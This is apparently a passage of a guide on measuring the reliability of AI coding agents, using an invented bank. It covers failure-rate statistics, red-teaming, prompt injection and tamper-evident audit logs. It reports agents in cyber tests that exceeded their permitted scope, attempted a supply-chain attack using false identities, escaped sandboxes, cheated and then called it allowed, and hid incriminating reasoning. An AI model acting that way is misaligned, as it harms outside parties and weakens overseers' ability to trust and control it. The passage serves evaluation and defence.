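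After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the bank accepts 200 AI-written changes a day, that bound still allows up to two bad changes a day on average. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs, or 150 days of changes at the same pace. A bound of one in a billion per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, requires about 3 billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years. One bad change in 300 would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

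A run can be one task for the agent or one operation of the finished software. The bank can simulate 30,000 retries against its payment service fairly easily, but collecting 30,000 changes written by the agent would take far more work, because someone has to judge each one.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy continuously would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

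Engineers normally fix faults as they find them, and reliability growth models use the record of failures to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli of NASA fitted such a model to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six recorded stages of bug removal. For this program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

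Another approach is to run three separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at very low failure rates. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies, a century of testing would most likely reveal none, as Butler and Finelli point out.

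*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the Knight–Leveson study with AI-written programs. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 acceptance cases. If those cases were independent, passing them all would support an upper bound of 1.5% on a program's failure rate. The researchers then ran the accepted programs on a million inputs, where zero failures would support a bound of about three in a million.

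In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a conclusion similar to Butler and Finelli's with a different argument. They consider an observer who starts with no view of how reliable the software is and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion already observed.

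Fixing a fault makes the problem worse, because the fix could introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except by running the repaired software for a long time without failure. If the bank repairs its retry feature after a failed run, it should restart its count of failure-free runs rather than just delete the failure from the record.

### Evidence from outside the test runs

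These limits apply to testing on its own. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and rejected the idea that one numerical limit fits all software. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests practical, so the main doubt could now be whether the test harness and oracle were correct. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

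A good record on earlier projects adds some evidence, but less than a firm might hope. Suppose a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects and nothing else is known about it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used the formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the chance that the next project succeeds after *n* successes and no failures. Here that chance is 11/12, or about 92%, and the formula assumes that the next project resembles the others.

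Proof can add evidence about untested inputs if its assumptions hold. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Such figures would help an assessor judge how likely a proved program is to contain no faults.

A simple, separate safeguard can reduce how reliable the complex software needs to be. UK nuclear guidance from 1991 did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. The bank could have its database refuse a second debit with the same user and key. That rule is small enough to check thoroughly, and it would block the double charge even if the agent tied the key to the session, as long as the agent couldn't change the rule.

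Bayesian methods can combine earlier evidence with test results by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating it after the runs. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced, needs only a partial belief about the failure rate. Its result is the least favourable one given by any prior that fits this belief.

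Suppose the bank wants to claim that at most one change in 1,000 is bad, and earlier evidence makes it 90% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above one in 1,000. After 1,000 clean runs, the bank's confidence in its claim is:

(0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) / (0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 95.7%

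The zero-failure bound would need about 3,000 runs to support the same claim at 95% confidence, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. The reduction in runs comes entirely from the prior belief. If the bank had started with 50% confidence instead of 90%, it would end up with 71%. If it could say only that it was 90% confident in the claim itself, its worst-case confidence would stay at 90% after any number of clean runs, because the prior could place all the probability just above and just below one in 1,000, where clean runs can't distinguish acceptable rates from unacceptable ones.

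Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that whether an assessment is conservative depends on the claim, the evidence and the statistical model. A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

### Assumptions that coding agents strain

The assumption that runs are independent is hard to defend for an agent, because an agent that misunderstands a repository will probably fail there repeatedly. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one operator classified 118 agent failures, nearly all from a six-week period. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of them, and these failures recurred throughout the period. This is only one person's record, but it shows that many failures can share a cause.

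Suppose the bank's 300 clean runs cover ten repositories, with 30 runs in each. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a repository are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The effective sample size is roughly the number of independent runs that would provide as much information as the actual runs. For *n* runs, with *m* in each repository, a standard approximation is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

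| Correlation within a repository | Effective sample size | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If the bank spread the same 300 runs over 150 repositories, a correlation of 0.5 would give an effective sample of 200 and a bound of 1.5%. The bank can't estimate the correlation from failure-free runs, because they contain no failures to compare. It would have to use an earlier evaluation in which the agent sometimes failed.

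More clean runs can reduce confidence. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) modelled assessors who allow a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters. As clean tests accumulate, the assessors' conservative confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean record increasingly fits another explanation, such as tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures. In the extreme case, where the first result determines all the others, software that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

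The runs also have to match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of task occurs in real use. Suppose the bank has 3,000 clean runs, which appear to support a failure rate of at most 0.1%, but only 30 of them involved payments. For payment changes alone, the bound is 9.5%. If payment changes make up a fifth of the agent's real work, bad payment changes could make up as much as 1.9% of all its work.

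An agent's profile is especially hard to define because, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, the agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. One answer is to narrow the claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives an example of a claim that covers a coding agent only for named kinds of action in a defined set of internal repositories, with a person approving every merge. The bank could then draw test tasks from that set in realistic proportions.

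Evidence from one setting may carry over to another, but only with a further assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to apply self-driving evidence from autumn and winter to spring and summer. The assessor has to state how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous. A bank moving an agent from internal tools to payments would struggle to argue that payments are no more dangerous.

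The calculations also assume that the tool stays the same throughout. A provider could update the model during the 150 days needed for 30,000 changes. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reliability also depends on the harness, memory, permissions and other parts of the system around the model. If the model or any of these parts is altered partway through, the bank is combining runs from different agents.

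A run is clean only if the bank would have noticed a failure. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but tests confirmed that it had solved the problem on only 44%. A bank that counted every submission as a success would have recorded no failures. If the checks catch a fraction *d* of bad changes, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean runs is about 3/(*dn*). With checks that catch one bad change in four, 300 such runs support an upper bound of about 4%. For the session-key fault, *d* is zero if no test logs in twice, so no number of apparently clean runs can bound its rate.

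### A proposal to certify AI by statistical bounds

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a statistical certificate that high-risk AI systems would need before deployment. The regulator would set δ, the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of input variations that the certificate covers. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate within that range is at most δ, which would not require looking inside the model.

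The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an input that the system classifies correctly, makes many small random changes to it, and each time records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA estimates how often a changed input would cause an error. gRoMA averages these estimates over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

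This method requires representative inputs, confidence scores and a normal distribution. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models often don't meet the last requirement when the changes imitate typing errors. The method suits a coding agent even less, because the agent produces a patch through many steps and has no single confidence score for whether the patch could charge a customer twice.

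Their worked example is an automatic braking system with a target failure rate of one in a billion per hour, but they report no measurements from it. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At a million images a second, testing that many would take about 73,000 years. The certificate may be practical for modest targets, but it is still subject to the limit that Butler and Finelli described.

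Levy and Perl leave the choice of an acceptable failure rate to the regulator and say that no major jurisdiction has made it. They want a public process to set the rate but don't specify how that process should work. The regulator and developer would also have to agree on which inputs count as normal use, and the developer would need a new certificate after any material update or change of use. A bank could adopt the first stage without the tools by deciding, before testing, how many double charges per million retries it would accept and under what conditions.

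The certificate covers random variation within the agreed range, so it does not cover deliberate attacks, in which someone can keep searching for an input that fails.

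## What does red-teaming a coding agent show?

A lost reply can cause a double charge by accident, but an attacker can study the bank's agent and keep trying until something works. In red-teaming, testers play that attacker. Their result is hard to interpret unless they settle these details before they start:

- the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want
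- the target configuration, meaning the exact model, harness, instructions, permissions, network access and safeguards under test
- the budget of attempts, time and money
- the success criterion, an observable event that counts as a successful attack
- the stopping rule, which determines when the testers stop

The invented bank might consider an outsider who can post on the public page of a software library that the payment service uses, but who can't enter the bank's own systems. The outsider wants the agent to reveal a password. The testers put a fake password in a copy of the repository and count an attack as successful if the password reaches a server they control. They make all 100 attempts at each of 20 scenarios, even after a success, because stopping at the first success would show that the agent can fail but give only a rough idea of how often. Testers can also use the results so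 far to decide when to stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has released a tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

An agent's configuration can change the result as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Adding a policy that told the model when to ask the user for approval reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%.

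### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in code, a web page or other material it reads as instructions. Language models are vulnerable to it because the user's request, the code and any web page the agent opens all reach the model as text, and the model has to infer which parts to obey. A harness can label outside text as untrusted, but the model may still follow it.

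A coding agent reads a lot of text that outsiders can write:

- Anyone can report an issue on a public project, and an agent that has to fix the issue will read the report.
- Documentation may come from a public website or a page that many people can edit.
- Dependencies, the outside libraries that a program uses, contain comments and instructions by people the bank doesn't know.
- Tool output, such as search results and error messages, can repeat text from any of these places.

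Suppose the bank's agent looks up how to store payment keys, and an attacker has planted a passage telling agents to tie each key to the login session. If the agent obeys, the code will contain the same fault that an accidental mistake would produce. Tests of the code might catch the fault, but they wouldn't show that an attacker had caused it.

OpenAI calls an attack direct when the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when the malicious text comes from third-party content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 but higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. A bank buying an agent that only its staff will use should pay more attention to the indirect rate.

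Refusal tests cover another threat, a user who asks for something harmful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, such as requests for malware, in tests. That figure does not show whether a poisoned bug report could mislead the agent.

An agent can also overstep its authority when nobody is attacking it. For example, it might hit a permission error while building the retry feature and use a colleague's credentials to get past it. To test for this, the bank would give the agent ordinary and difficult tasks without any malicious text, and record every action outside its permitted scope. It should report these results separately from the injection results, because a filter on incoming text might stop an injection but would not stop this behaviour,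 while limits on the agent's access help with both.

### One success, or none

A successful attack proves that the tested configuration can fail, once the testers confirm that the recorded event happened. If no attack succeeds, the bank knows only that this team found none within its budget. The bounds from failure-free runs don't help much here, because a future attacker will choose whatever works.

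A red team can easily miss a working attack. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the released version of ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws and at first believed that the product's protections made them useless to an attacker. If CAISI had stopped there, it would have reported no exploitable flaw. Instead, it combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. Because CAISI attacked the released version, its success applied directly to the product that customers were using.

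An attacker usually gets more than one try. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 tries, the success rate per try would have to be no more than about one in 10,000. A report that gives a success rate without the number of attempts is therefore of little use.

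Repeated attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reported figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026, in which a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. One likely reason for the slower rise is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of attempts in half the scenarios and never succeed in the other half. The average is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts an attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, compared with 63% if every scenario had the same 1% rate. The bank should measure success at several attempt counts and report the results by scenario, instead of calculating them from the single-attempt rate.

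### Injection rates in 2026

The February figures were for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. SuperAlign, a secondary source, reports from the same system card that none of 200 attempts succeeded when the task was constrained coding in a terminal. Even if those attempts were independent and representative of likely attacks, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt.

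OpenAI reports an outside benchmark of GPT-6 Astra that used 1,810 attacks the security firm Gray Swan selected from its public contests earlier in 2026. The attacks used malicious text intended to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money.

| Model | Type of task | Safeguards | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | Off or on | 200 | 0% |
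| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, computer use and tool use | Not stated | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use and tool use | On | 15 | 8.5% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic rates aren't comparable, because the attacks, tasks and attempt counts differ. The comparison between Sol and Astra is better evidence and shows a large improvement. But a bank can't take 8.5% as the rate for a coding agent, because the benchmark also covers agents that do other work. The coding rate could well be lower. Help Net Security reported that most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on Gray Swan's benchmark was in graphical computer use.

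An attacker might also make more than 15 attempts. If scenarios differ in difficulty but attempts at the same scenario are independent, Astra's rate after 100 attempts would be between 8.5% and about 45%. The lower figure applies if all the vulnerable scenarios have failed by the fifteenth attempt, and the higher figure applies if every scenario is equally vulnerable.

On OpenAI's automated test of indirect attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. Over 15 independent tries, a failure rate of 0.21% would give an attacker about a 3% chance of success, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra, which may have made it especially good at resisting attacks of that type.

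Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic ran its tests of agents without the extra safeguards in the released product. But Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than the other models compared, so resistance to injection doesn't imply resistance to misuse.

### Agents that overstepped in AISI's tests

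In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

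In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project, apparently to help solve the challenge. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the real target uses. The agent created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

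AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, but its set-up contributed to what happened. OpenAI writes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents exceeded the permitted scope even with correct instructions.

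The totals imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. These are poor estimates of how often either model would overstep elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI notes that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available, so the test shows only that the models underlying the commercial products are capable of such behaviour. It didn't measure how often a released product fails with its classifiers on, or test whether those classifiers would have stopped the attacks. The result is still a reason for a bank to restrict its agent's internet access, because coding agents often need to download things too.

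AISI then built a simulation to study this behaviour without touching live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the September results. A pre-release version of Astra carried out a complete, unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to permit work only on listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

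Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A bank that lets software answer its agent's requests for permission could have the same problem.

The cyber classifiers were off in this test too. The result supports the claim that Astra attacked more often than Sol in this simulation, but it doesn't mean that 29.2% of a bank's coding sessions would include an attack. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The bank would need a test with the safeguards switched on to find out how often they succeed.

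In OpenAI's own tests, Astra did better than Sol, the reverse of AISI's result. In one test, OpenAI gave agents extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut in the systems around them. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In another, where a warning or access restriction blocked the agent, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The rankings can differ because the tests gave the models different opportunities to break rules. AISI's simulation involved open-source projects and their developers, while OpenAI's shortcut test covered only two planted services. OpenAI warns that Astra's rate of zero in the shortcut test doesn't show that it would respect every limit in real use.

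Testers can't rely on the agent to report when it oversteps. In an earlier AISI study of cyber evaluations, five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, The Decoder reported. AISI found that models often described their cheating as allowed when asked about it afterwards. The success criterion should therefore depend on recorded actions, such as a file the agent opened or a connection it made.

### What weakens a clean result

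A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing versions, but it becomes less informative as developers train against it. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models do so well on them. Its jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, partly address this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use in training. Attackers who see how a defence responds can adapt to it, so a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one.

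A model may also recognise that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The drop could reflect better behaviour in general, better behaviour when the model suspects a test, or both.

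A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or attack freely because it thinks the targets are fake. AISI named this as the main limitation of its September result. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low for real settings.

Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test only if it writes that suspicion down. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It is also difficult to hide the test from the agent. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

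A more realistic test gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's Codex tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. These tasks are closer to normal work than a test with a planted shortcut, but they represent OpenAI's work, not a bank's. The invented bank could run a similar test on copies of its past tasks, keeping the real file names, tools and instructions but using fake credentials.

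Differences between the test setup and the deployed system can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is. With safeguards off, an agent may fail more often than the deployed product would. An agent may seem safer than it is if the test repository contains no credentials worth stealing, or if the agent has internet access only in production. The bank should therefore test the system it plans to run. A separate test with the safeguards off can show how much the result depends on them.

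Small differences in scoring affect the measured rates. Anthropic's Siren evaluation also used weakened sandboxes, but it used routine tasks and distinguished attempts to reach outside resources from misuse of them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, well below the 39% and 21% in the other test. Neither set of rates estimates everyday behaviour.

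### Assuring the test environment

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

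Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, and all four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They also ran without the released products' cyber safeguards.

The incidents show that a statement in a prompt can't isolate a test, but they don't establish that Claude would knowingly attack a real company or that the released product would do the same. Nobody noticed the breaches when they happened, so nobody could tell from the original results that the environment was faulty.

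A faulty environment can also distort a capability score without harming anyone outside. In a later AISI test, two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router misconfiguration let them imitate connections from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could evade a good security team.

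Before the invented bank tests its agent, it should try to make forbidden connections from the test environment and confirm that they fail. It should also send the fake password to the testers' server and check that the harness records a successful attack. The bank also needs to confirm that the agent can complete each task without breaking the rules. During the test, it should monitor the agent live and be able to stop it. AISI's monitoring of its July test wasn't designed for that evaluation, and its staff discovered the problem only after a general security alert. The bank should also reset the environment after each run so that one agent can't leave behind anything that helps the next.

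### Reporting the result and testing the fix

A useful red-team report contains:

- the threat model, including the attacks that the team left out
- the exact configuration, dates and safeguards, with every difference from the planned deployment
- the testers' skills, budget, access and stopping rule, and any commercial interest in the outcome
- the success criterion and how the team checked that the harness could detect a success
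- the number of scenarios and attempts, with success rates for each type of task and at several attempt counts
- separate results for injection, misuse and unprompted overstepping
- every successful attack in enough detail for the bank to repeat it, under restricted access
- signs that the agent recognised the test, and any faults in the environment
- the fixes, the retest results and the failures that remain

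The conclusion should be as narrow as the evidence. The bank could defend a statement that three testers made 2,000 attempts to obtain a fake password through library documentation, with the production safeguards on, and that none succeeded. That result is far from enough to show that the agent is secure against prompt injection.

If an attack succeeds, the number of repeats needed to test a fix depends on how often the attack worked before the fix. If it worked on 5% of tries and the fix did nothing, it would still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. The bank would need 59 repeats to bring that chance below 5%. It should also try variations, because a filter might block the original wording but miss a paraphrase. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to check that earlier problems haven't returned, and runs new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

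What else the bank has to retest depends on the fix. As with a benchmark, the bank should repeat the whole exercise after changing the model or the agent's instructions. For a narrower fix, such as a rule that blocks all connections to one server, the bank can test the rule directly, then check whether the agent can reach the same server by another route or send the password elsewhere. The bank should also retest after adding tools, permissions or sources of outside text, even if the model hasn't changed, because they give an attacker new ways in or more to gain.

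Exame notes that an access rule letting an agent connect to a website permits everything the agent can do there, not just the operation the firm intended. If the bank lets its agent download a library from a code-hosting site, the agent may also be able to post there. The retest should therefore include attempts to send data out through sites the agent is allowed to use.

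## What can an audit log prove about what an agent did?

Red-teaming tests what an agent might do under attack. To find out what the agent did while it built the retry feature, the invented bank needs an audit log, which is a time-ordered record of the session.

### What a session record should hold

Most projects keep their code in Git, a system that stores each saved set of changes, called a commit, with an author, a date and a short message. A Git history lacks most of what an auditor would want to know about an agent:

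| Item | Example from the retry feature | What Git holds |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request to add retries, and any later instructions | Only what someone copies into the commit message |
| Model and harness versions | The model the bank requested and the one that ran | Nothing |
| Inputs | The specification and web pages the agent read | The project's files, but not which ones the agent read |
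| Tool calls and results | The test command and its output | Nothing |
| File changes | Every edit, including those the agent later undid | The committed versions |
| Approvals | Who allowed the agent to download a library | Nothing |
| Identity | The account under which each action ran | An author's name, which the committer can set freely |

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format that covers much of this. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and they describe the design but don't report any use of it. The format has separate fields for the model a firm requested and the model that ran, so it could reveal that a different model had been silently substituted. Both fields are optional, but a bank should require them, because without them it can't tell which evaluation of the tool applies to the session.

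The record also has to link each session to the commit it led to. Several sessions may contribute to one commit, and an auditor tracing a double charge back to the code needs to find all of those sessions.

### Testimony and observation

When the agent finishes, it may report that it added the feature and that all the tests passed. That report is testimony, because its only source is the agent itself. If the test server separately records the command, the time and the result, that entry is an observation, which is stronger evidence because the agent doesn't write it.

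An observation covers only what the recording component can detect. The harness might accurately record that a script called `payment_tests` finished without an error, even if the agent wrote the script and all the script does is log in once. The harness might also record a command that starts another program, but not the websites that program contacts.

The agent must not be able to change the record either. Kainan and Hershman would keep the stored logs out of reach of every tool the agent can call. They would also have the release process treat a missing session record as a failure, because a session that never reached the collector leaves no record of anything that went wrong in it.

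### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces.

A toy hash chain can be worked out by hand. Each entry has a code number, and the chain starts from 0. An entry's hash is the last two digits of this sum: the previous hash multiplied by 7, plus the entry's code number.

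| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the specification | 45 | 7 × 0 + 45 = 45 | 45 |
| 2. A test fails because it finds two debits | 83 | 7 × 45 + 83 = 398 | 98 |
| 3. The agent submits the change | 26 | 7 × 98 + 26 = 712 | 12 |

Suppose someone rewrites entry 2 as a passing test, with code 84. The second hash becomes 99, and the third becomes 19 (7 × 99 + 26 = 719). The log still lists 12 as the third hash, so the check fails.

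A careful forger would also replace the stored hashes, making the chain consistent again. To detect this, the bank has to keep a checkpoint, such as the final hash of 12, where the forger can't change it. Signing the checkpoint would also tie it to an identity.

Deleting entry 3 is even easier because the remaining hashes, 45 and 98, are still correct. Only a checkpoint or a count of entries held elsewhere would expose the deletion. If the harness never recorded the failed test, the chain and its checkpoint would still match. The bank could discover the gap only from an independent source, such as a test server that recorded two test runs when the log contained one.

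A Git history is a hash chain, because each commit's hash covers the previous commit's hash, and it has the same weakness. Someone with enough permission can rewrite recent commits, and the new history will appear valid unless there is another copy of the old one to compare it with.

### Five properties of a log

Hash chains address only one of the properties that make a log useful:

| Property | What the auditor needs to know | How far technique can secure it |
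|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone altered or removed an entry? | Almost fully, up to the latest checkpoint outside the agent's reach |
| Completeness | Does the log include every relevant event? | Partly, by sending all actions through one recorded gateway and comparing counts with other systems |
| Attribution | Which agent or person acted? | Partly, by giving each agent its own account |
| Interpretability | Can a reader work out what an entry means? | Partly, with fixed formats and stored outputs |
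| Timely reading | Did someone read the log and act soon enough to limit the harm? | Only in part, because an alert still needs someone to act on it |

A log can have some of these properties without the others. At Bashi AI, for example, a perfect hash chain over the 71 disputed approvals would have preserved the name of the technical lead's account without showing which decisions were his. Separate accounts for the agents would have helped, though an auditor still might not know whether a person had told an agent to approve a change.

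### What 45 real sessions left unclear

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) of Intel measured some of these problems in ordinary work. Their prototype, also called Soei, turns an agent's transcripts into a hash-chained record. They applied it to all 45 GitHub Copilot agent sessions on Khan's workstation, which ran from April to October 2026 and included 20,577 tool runs.

- The developer's prompts led to code edits 893 times. In an estimated 23.4% of these cases, the agent ran no check after its last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%).
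- The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files for them. For 57.8% of these, it had run no check between the edit and the mark.
- Of 3,548 edits that the agent requested, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would show all of them as made.
- In 24 pairs of sessions, one session read a file that another had written. Linking sessions that ran within ten minutes of each other found only 6 of these pairs, because the typical gap was 8.8 days.

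Logs can be hard to interpret. Khan and Kumar K S's first set of rules for recognising a check classified 42.1% of edits as unchecked, but it did not count informal checks, such as loading the changed code to see whether it ran. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all checks. A later version of the rules wrongly counted a command that copied a script to another machine as a test of the script. Khan found both errors only by reading the sequences of actions himself.

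The final rules detect whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so the share of edits without a *successful* check could be higher than 23.4%. The share that nobody checked could be lower, because the developer may have tested some changes outside the agent. The study covers one developer and one product, and Khan audited his own sessions, so it is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how common they are at a bank.

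The log's integrity was easy to check. The hash chain detected a deliberate change to one of 42,398 entries, and checking the whole chain took about a third of a second on a laptop. Khan and Kumar K S also say the chain can show that a record is complete, but it can't do that without a separate count of how many entries there should be.

The later parts of long sessions are easy to miss. A viewer that loaded only the first 2 MiB of each transcript would omit 48.1% of the data, all from six sessions.

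### The Hugging Face incident

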